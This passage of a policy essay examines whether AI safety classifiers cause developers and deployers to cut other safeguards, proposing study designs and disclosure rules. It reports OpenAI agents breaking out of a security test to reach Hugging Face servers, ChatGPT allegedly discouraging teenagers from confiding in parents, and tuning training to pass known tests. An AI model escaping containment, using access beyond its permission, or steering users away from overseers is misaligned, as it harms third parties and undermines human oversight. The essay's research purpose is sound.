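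In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "AI-powered" marketing service called "Active Listening". The agency alleged that the firms had deceived customers with false claims about the service. The case did not concern safety, but it shows that companies can overstate what an AI product does even without a guardrail to give them confidence in it.

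Both cases ended in settlements, which bind the companies but aren't court findings that the allegations were true. The FTC is at an earlier stage with the large AI developers. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms, with demands covering safeguarding practices and marketing materials. Those documents could show whether the people who wrote the marketing had seen the test results, which nobody can tell from public statements.

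### Who pays when a safeguard fails

The state suits could reduce moral hazard by moving some of the losses back to the developer. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, refunds for users, and damages.

How much this would deter OpenAI depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 50 misleading statements, the basic penalty would be $500,000, but if it counted each of 100,000 misled users, it would be $1 billion. Both counts are hypothetical, but a developer deciding how much to spend on safety would face the same uncertainty.

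OpenAI is contesting liability in a private suit in Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

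If courts accept that argument, victims will bear the losses in such cases. Even if courts reject it, they could base a duty to warn on what the company knew, which would expose a developer that monitors conversations closely to more liability than one that doesn't. Companies would then have a legal reason to avoid monitoring accounts for signs of misuse, one of the more promising external guardrails.

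*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered that the states refused to accept that. Altman's position is at least franker than a promise of safety, but it would be easier to defend if the people harmed were the ones who benefit, or if the company compensated them.

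Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than a customer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter on behalf of a coalition of states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised OpenAI for running the test "without production classifiers" and for not confirming that the test environment was isolated. With the external guardrails off, the only protections were the agents' own training and the isolation of the test environment, and both failed. Because the agents were running a security test, their behaviour is weak evidence of what the model would do in ordinary use.

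A model-only test requires turning off the classifiers, so doing that was not careless in itself. The containment failed. Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Depending on the wording, such an order could also block the model-only tests that would show how weak a model is without its guardrails.

### What deployers have to add themselves

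In its catalogue entry for Grok 4, Microsoft says deployers should write safety instructions into the system prompt and use its content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, both to manage the model's behaviour and to comply with Microsoft's code of conduct. It says they should also run their own evaluations before putting the model into a product, because the model can produce some kinds of harm that the filter doesn't cover.

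Microsoft sells the filter it recommends, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the model's weaknesses. But it also sells access to the model, and it admitted that the filter has gaps. That warning should discourage deployers from relying too much on a single safeguard. It could be more useful if it included the filter's false negative rate, since "may not cover everything" is true of every filter.

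The entry also makes it harder for a deployer to blame Microsoft later, because the company told its customers in writing to test the model and add protection. Who would pay an injured user still depends on the contracts and the law, and software contracts often limit what a supplier owes. A small deployer could therefore be responsible for harm involving a model it didn't train and a filter it can't inspect.

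A deployer can do this job well only if it can see how the model behaves without the filter. For Grok 4, Microsoft put safety benchmarks in a separate tab of the catalogue. Since Microsoft advises customers to add the filter, those scores probably describe the model alone, but the entry doesn't make this clear. xAI's later model cards are less helpful because their scores may already include the effect of xAI's filters. A deployer therefore can't tell how much its own filter will have to catch.

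Deployers know even less about how developers train their models. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gave xAI 0 on all 20 of its indicators about training data, including how the developer filters the data and why. A deployer therefore couldn't learn whether xAI had removed dangerous material before training, which would matter if the external filter failed.

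### When customers believe the claim

Overstating how well a guardrail works adds risk when it persuades customers to drop their own checks. Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests, all of which the model would answer. The company's own filter misses 25%, so 250 harmful answers get through. The model's developer then adds a filter and advertises that it misses only 1%. The company expects 10 harmful answers to get past the developer's filter alone, so it switches off its own.

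| Share the developer's filter really misses | Harmful answers if the company keeps its filter | Harmful answers if it drops its filter | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as advertised | 2.5 | 10 | 3% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 50 | 16% |
| 20% | 50 | 200 | 75% |
| 25% | 62.5 | 250 | 100% |
| 40% | 100 | 400 | 200% |

The company makes the same choice in every row, which is sensible if the claim is true. If the developer's filter misses 20%, the false claim results in 150 extra harmful answers. If the developer's filter misses more than the company's old filter did, the new safeguard leaves users worse off than before. The figures are invented and calculated as if the two filters fail independently.

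An honest figure can have the same effect if the deployer applies it to the wrong attacks. A deployer that planned around the 3% miss rate of xAI's biology filter would be badly exposed to prompt injection. xAI also published the higher miss rate for prompt injection, so its customers could have avoided that mistake.

Parents are also a check, since OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission. That rule assumes that parents can judge the risk. Parents who believe that humans oversee ChatGPT, or who trust the app's age rating, may look at fewer of their children's conversations. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing information with their parents. If so, parents who had been told not to worry would also have had less chance to notice a problem.

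Reading a safety claim could plausibly lead parents or deployers to drop their checks, but nobody appears to have measured how many do.

### Do guardrails cause the overclaiming?

Exaggeration helps companies sell products, with or without a guardrail. Cox Media Group had no safety filter to make it overconfident, and most of what the states call OpenAI's façade of safety has nothing to do with filters. A company that exaggerates about a guarded product might have exaggerated just as much about an unguarded one.

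To show that a guardrail led a company to overclaim, we would need evidence that its claims grew by more than its test results justified after it added the guardrail, while similar companies without one kept their claims the same. Public statements are easy to date, but tests that correspond to them are rare.

Guardrails could make companies' claims more accurate. A company can measure and publish a classifier's miss rate, whereas a general promise that a model is trustworthy is hard to check. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 included what outside testers had achieved against its classifiers, along with Anthropic's own verdict that the classifiers were robust. More detailed claims also give critics more to fault, so a company that publishes figures may look worse than one that publishes slogans.

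A company may also promise safety before it builds the guardrail. If it has told parents its product is safe and then faces complaints or a lawsuit, it has a strong reason to add protections that support the claim. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens two months after Florida sued, and in October it cited its protections for young users in its defence against the other states. But it had been working on age prediction since at least September 2025, so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit prompted the launch.

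## How a study could measure the offset in AI products

An AI company changes many things in the months around a classifier's launch, so comparing its products before and after can't show which changes the classifier caused. Economists who study new laws have the same problem, and they often compare how much the affected group changed with how much an unaffected group did. A similar comparison is possible within one company because each classifier covers only some kinds of harm.

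### What to measure, and when

The event to study is the launch of a classifier. A company may have several launches, because it can add safeguards in stages. Anthropic, for instance, planned to pair real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks offline. A model released on the same day as a classifier may have finished its safety training before anyone knew how well the classifier would work. Any neglect of safety training would then first appear in the next model.

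Five outcomes could reveal a change in the company's behaviour:

- the model-only failure rate, meaning how often the model gives a harmful answer with its external guardrails switched off
- the staff and computation that the company spends on safety training
- the time between the final safety test and release
- the uses and customers that the company permits
- the strength of its public safety claims

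The failure rate suits the main design best because a tester can measure it separately for each kind of harm. A release date applies to the whole model, so a study of release times would have to compare companies. To measure public claims, a study could compare the system cards of several developers, as Samadi (2026) did in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, and hide the dates so that the people scoring the wording don't know which claims came after the classifier.

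A study needs to test three versions of each model: one that refuses nothing, one with safety training but no filters, and one with both. Crowding out would be visible only in the second. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing every model with and without its protections, but its "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing and its "post-mitigation" model may have safety training, filters or both. Those two tests may therefore leave out the version with safety training alone.

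| Version tested | Safety training | External guardrails | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | No | No | What the model is able to do |
| Model-only | Yes | No | What gets past its own refusals |
| Whole system | Yes | Yes | What gets through to users |

### The main comparison

Suppose a company launches a classifier for biology but has none for fraud. Testers run the same model-only tests on the last model before the launch and on the first model whose safety training began after the launch. The figures in this example are invented.

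| Harm area | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (covered by the classifier) | 6% | 15% | +9 points |
| Fraud (not covered) | 6% | 8% | +2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 7 points |

Fraud has no classifier, so the 2-point rise there reflects everything else that changed between the two models. If biology would have risen by the same 2 points without its classifier, the remaining 7 points are the classifier's effect on the model's training. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

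The result depends on that assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can run the same calculation on earlier pairs of models, when neither area gained a classifier. If biology had already been worsening by 3 points more than fraud with each release, only 4 of the 7 points would be left to explain. If the gap between the two areas had varied by 5 or 10 points for no clear reason, a 7-point difference would be weak evidence of an offset.

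It also helps to choose areas that start with similar failure rates. Fraud's rate rose from 6% to 8%, an increase of 2 points, or one third. If biology had started at 12%, a researcher could reasonably expect it to rise by the same 2 points or by the same third, which would be 4 points, and the result would depend on which they chose.

The test also has to be large enough. With 200 prompts for each of the four measurements, the margin of error on the 7 points is about 8 points either way, so the true figure could be zero. With 1,000 prompts, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. The larger problem is that one launch at one company gives a single observation, however many prompts are used. A convincing study would need several launches, preferably at several companies.

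The offset is the share of the expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. It can't be read directly from those 7 points, because the classifier will catch many of the extra harmful answers. Suppose 1,000 harmful biology requests arrive. Without the classifier, the model would have answered 8% of them, or 80. The table shows what happens at different miss rates, assuming the classifier is equally likely to miss any harmful request.

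| Share the classifier misses | Harmful answers expected with unchanged training | Harmful answers with the weaker training | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 15 | 10% |
| 20% | 16 | 30 | 22% |
| 40% | 32 | 60 | 58% |
| 60% | 48 | 90 | 131% |

The same classifier could belong in the top row on ordinary tests and in the bottom row after someone publishes a new jailbreak, so researchers also have to measure its miss rate under attack. In the bottom row, the public gets 90 harmful answers, compared with 80 if the company had never built the classifier.

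The calculation also leaves out the release decision. If the company opens the product to more people because it has the classifier, and harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 1,500, the offset in the top row doubles to about 20%. Scores on the model-only tests would stay the same, so the study has to measure the number of harmful requests as well as failure rates.

Spillovers between the two areas can distort the estimate in either direction. A company that feels safer with a biology classifier might relax its training everywhere, which would weaken fraud refusals too and hide part of the effect. Or it might move its biology staff to fraud, which would improve fraud refusals and make the neglect of biology look larger than it was. Records of what the safety staff worked on would help distinguish these cases.

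### Three other comparisons

Some companies publish the weights of one model and host another, and only the hosted one is sure to stay behind a classifier. If relying on classifiers leads companies to do less safety training, the hosted model's own refusals should weaken relative to the open-weight model's after the classifier launches. A study would need to compare the two models both before and after the launch, because a company has good reason to train an open-weight model more carefully anyway. Open-weight models are easier to study than hosted ones. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested models without their providers' moderation, which made it easier to attribute the results to the models themselves but excluded commercial systems.

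Companies also sell the same model through several routes, such as an app and a programming interface, and may filter only some of them. Comparing routes can show how much the filter stops in real use and whether misuse moves to another route. It can't show crowding out, because the model's training is the same on every route. Suppose the app receives 800 harmful requests a month and the unfiltered interface 200. If the company filters the app and 300 of those requests move to the interface, someone studying only the app would count them as stopped. Each route needs its own test, because the product around the model differs. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* makes this point about testing in general and recommends tests that reflect how real users interact with the finished system.

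A randomised trial would give the best causal evidence, and deployers are the most practical subjects because there are many of them. According to IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, teams under time pressure often add guardrails to a powerful general-purpose model. A model provider planning a better classifier could switch it on for a random half of its deployers first, and tell a random half of each group about the upgrade. Comparing the four resulting groups would separate the effect of the added protection from the effect of feeling safer, much as the privacy experiments did with students.

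Six months later, researchers would check which deployers had kept their own filters, how often they tested their products and what new uses they allowed. If 60% of uninformed deployers kept their filters, detecting a fall to 45% would take about 170 deployers in each of the two groups. The provider shouldn't withhold protection against the worst harms, such as help with weapons, for an experiment. For less dangerous content, randomising the order of a gradual rollout would avoid most of that objection. The trial would show only how deployers behave, and the model's developer might react quite differently.

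If a developer planned classifiers for several similar kinds of harm, it could run something closer to an experiment on itself by introducing the classifiers in random order. The developer would then not choose which harms to cover first, although there may be too few comparable harms for a precise result.

### What could mislead the study

More capable models can fail safety tests more often even when developers haven't neglected safety training. A weak model asked a hard biology question may give a useless answer, which counts as safe. Suppose the unrestricted version of the old model could usefully answer 40% of the test's dangerous questions, and the version with safety training answered 6%. For the new model, the figures are 80% and 12%. The failure rate has doubled, but the training still stops 85% of the useful answers the unrestricted model could give. Comparing each model with its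 own unrestricted version removes most of this problem.

Harder tests produce the same false alarm. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a monthly security ranking, one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 91.03 to 73.31 between editions. A published model doesn't change from month to month, so the drop presumably came from a change in the test. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models each question in several altered forms. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted only the worst answer to each question instead of the average.

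The choice of grader can also affect the result. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated safety graders agreed only moderately to substantially (0.47 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although the overall trends were similar across graders. Comparing areas cancels out a change in the test that affects both equally, but it doesn't correct for a change that makes only the biology questions harder. In that case, researchers would again need to run the old and new models on the same questions with the same grader.

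Better training methods can hide a drop in effort. Suppose a new method would have cut failures from 6% to 3% in both biology and fraud, but the company put less effort into biology, where failures stayed at 6%. The biology results alone would show no change, but comparing them with fraud would show that failures in biology were 3 points higher than they would otherwise have been.

The classifier may itself improve training, because the bad answers it catches show the training team where the model is weak. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when the company's detection systems find harmful outputs, the safeguards team can work with the fine-tuning teams on changes such as updating the reward models used in training. The study should count this improvement as an effect of the classifier. Counting it would make the offset smaller, or even negative.

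Companies also use test results to guide training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a critical reading of the Claude 4 system card, describes a process in which a company runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model and adjusts the training until the model passes most of them. This process ensures that the released model does well on those tests. An unchanged score on a company's own test is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, so the study needs some questions that the training team has never seen.

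Planned cuts in over-refusal are harder to classify. Tests that score both harmful answers and needless refusals, such as the FORTRESS ranking from Scale Labs, can show that a company has moved its threshold. But the company might have moved it because the new classifier made it comfortable doing so, and researchers would need its internal records to find out. I would count such a change as part of the offset and list the drop in over-refusal next to it as a benefit.

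The most serious problem is that companies choose where to put their classifiers. They tend to put them where danger is growing fastest, so biology might have worsened more than fraud even without a classifier, and a study would then overestimate the offset. A study could also underestimate the offset if a company builds a classifier after one unusually bad test result, because that result was partly bad luck and the next one would probably be better anyway.

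### How to read the result

The concern that developers cut back on safety training would look weak if, across several launches, the failure rate changed by about as much in covered areas as in uncovered ones and spending on safety training held steady. The estimate would also need to be precise. If the study in the worked example could rule out an effect larger than 2 percentage points, and the classifier missed 10% of harmful requests, the offset from weaker training would be at most about 3%. This result wouldn't rule out earlier releases or stronger claims, since a company can train its model as carefully as ever and still release it too soon.

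Under sensible reallocation, model-only results would worsen, but the risk from the whole system, under attack and with all users counted, would still fall. In the worked example with a 10% miss rate, the public gets 15 harmful answers, compared with 80 if there were no classifier. The top row of that table is a case of reallocation and the bottom row a case of harm, even though the model is the same in both. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart without testing the classifier against people who are trying to beat it.

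A simple failure rate is a poor measure of how well a system resists attack, because it depends on how hard the attackers tried. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each model. Among four leading models, the highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest. Repeating that test with every release would show whether the whole system was getting harder to break while the model inside it got weaker.

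### What data exist now

Outsiders can see parts of the first outcome and very little of the others. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' safety reports in early 2025, they found that few had tested models both with and without protections. OpenAI's report on its o1 model came closest to doing so. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected version, while Anthropic focused on a "low-refusal" version without defining how low. Meta described some tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests.

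Reporting has improved somewhat since. Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* reports that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the success rates of prompt-injection attacks with and without safeguards. xAI published separate figures for Grok 4.1 and its input filter in November 2025. No company has published a consistent series of figures for each harm area from before and after a classifier launch.

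A study could partly observe release timing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded whether companies ran their final safety tests on the version they released, and for some companies the entry was "Not Mentioned". If the final test was on an earlier version, the number of days between test and release doesn't mean much.

AI companies disclose almost nothing about their spending on safety training. In Stanford CRFM's transparency index, xAI scored zero for disclosing its training computation, its total computation including experiments, and the length of its final training run. Even a company with full marks could keep its safety spending private, because the index covers totals but not how much went to safety.

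Independent panels of models are the most promising public source of data. Emmerson and colleagues' panel scores models on four kinds of risk. Classifiers commonly cover two of them, weapons and cyberattacks, but rarely cover the other two, manipulation and loss of control. Repeating the panel over time would let a study compare trends in the covered and uncovered risks. But the panel's altered questions preserved the original harm in only 83% of sampled cases, and manipulation was the least consistent area, so scores for the uncovered risks would be noisy. Outsiders also can't switch off a hosted model's filters, so the panel would measure the model and its filters together.

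The best data are probably in the safety reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code for the most capable models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company to submit a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The company must compare the model's risk with protections in place to the risk from its fully tested capabilities. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways.

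The Code has two gaps for this purpose. Its comparison uses the two extremes, so a company could comply without reporting how the model does with safety training alone. Companies also need to publish only summaries, with sensitive details removed. The Code requires companies to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money, information and computation, but not to publish what they spend. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's technology department, interprets this duty mainly as a question of who is responsible and covers resources in less depth.

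The AI Office can request the missing information. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It could use these powers to run the study itself and publish only the results.

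American state laws offer less. Bowen and colleagues noted that SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, didn't explicitly require results with and without protections. California's later law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a separate score for the model without its classifiers.

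### Rules that would limit the offset and produce the evidence

Regulators could require companies to report model-only and whole-system results separately, for each harm area and each release. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes a suitable format, a table with a row for each kind of safety test and a column for each way of deploying the model. It found that one common set-up, which splits a job into pieces and combines the answers, lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 1 to 38 points, depending on the model. Existing reporting formats don't fit this purpose well. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that one earlier format documents a whole AI service and would need adapting to separate evidence about the model from properties of the surrounding service.

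This rule would make neglect visible and so give companies a reason to avoid it. It would also take time, since the Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most kinds of risk, and a third set of tests adds to that. Running a dangerous model without its classifiers requires secure facilities, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Publishing the results could tell attackers which models' filters are worth trying to get past. Bowen and colleagues propose giving detailed results to approved government bodies and setting minimum requirements for what the public sees, which seems a reasonable compromise.

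A minimum standard for the model alone would limit the offset directly. If a rule capped the model-only failure rate at 10% in the worked example, the company could not have let it reach 15%. The offset would fall from 10% to 3% when the classifier misses a tenth of harmful requests, and from 131% to 38% when it misses 60%. In Laufer and colleagues' model, minimum standards for the developer never backfire, though companies might still treat the cap as a target. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that some AI developers already use, but it does not limit how weak the underlying model may become.

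The obvious drawback of a high standard is more refusals. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* criticizes models for refusing to explain a working exploit to defenders, who then lose time during a live attack. Cisco has an interest here because it sells security products, but the problem is real. A company can lift a classifier for trusted customers far more easily than it can remove refusals from the model. A high standard would also forbid some of the sensible reallocation described above.

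*AI Snake Oil* argues that safety depends mostly on context, and anyone who accepts this would object that the standard measures the wrong thing. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* defends keeping some safeguards in the model. A minimum standard can respect both views if it covers only requests that are harmful in almost any setting, such as plainly worded requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon. It should apply to versions on general sale and to published weights, and leave room for restricted versions like Mythos 5. For published weights, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes testing for a decline in safety after each round of changes.

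Finally, companies should have to test again whenever they loosen a restriction because of a safeguard. Other industries already do this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new review of the case, such as a model update or a change in who can use the system. Samwald and colleagues included similar triggers in the Code, and a rule that companies test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their decision depends on it.

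But under the Code, a company that deliberately alters a model must finish the new assessment before the altered version goes on the market. If it permits a new use without changing the model, it only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". OpenAI's adult mode combined both kinds of change. Requiring the assessment first in either case would also give researchers a dated measurement just before each loosening, which the main comparison needs.

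The rule would delay releases, and a rival not subject to it could release first. Changes that only tighten a safeguard should be exempt, or companies would be slower to fix flaws. If companies had to test only when they publicly cited a safeguard as their reason for loosening restrictions, they would soon stop giving reasons. The duty to test should therefore apply to any loosening, whatever the company says about it.
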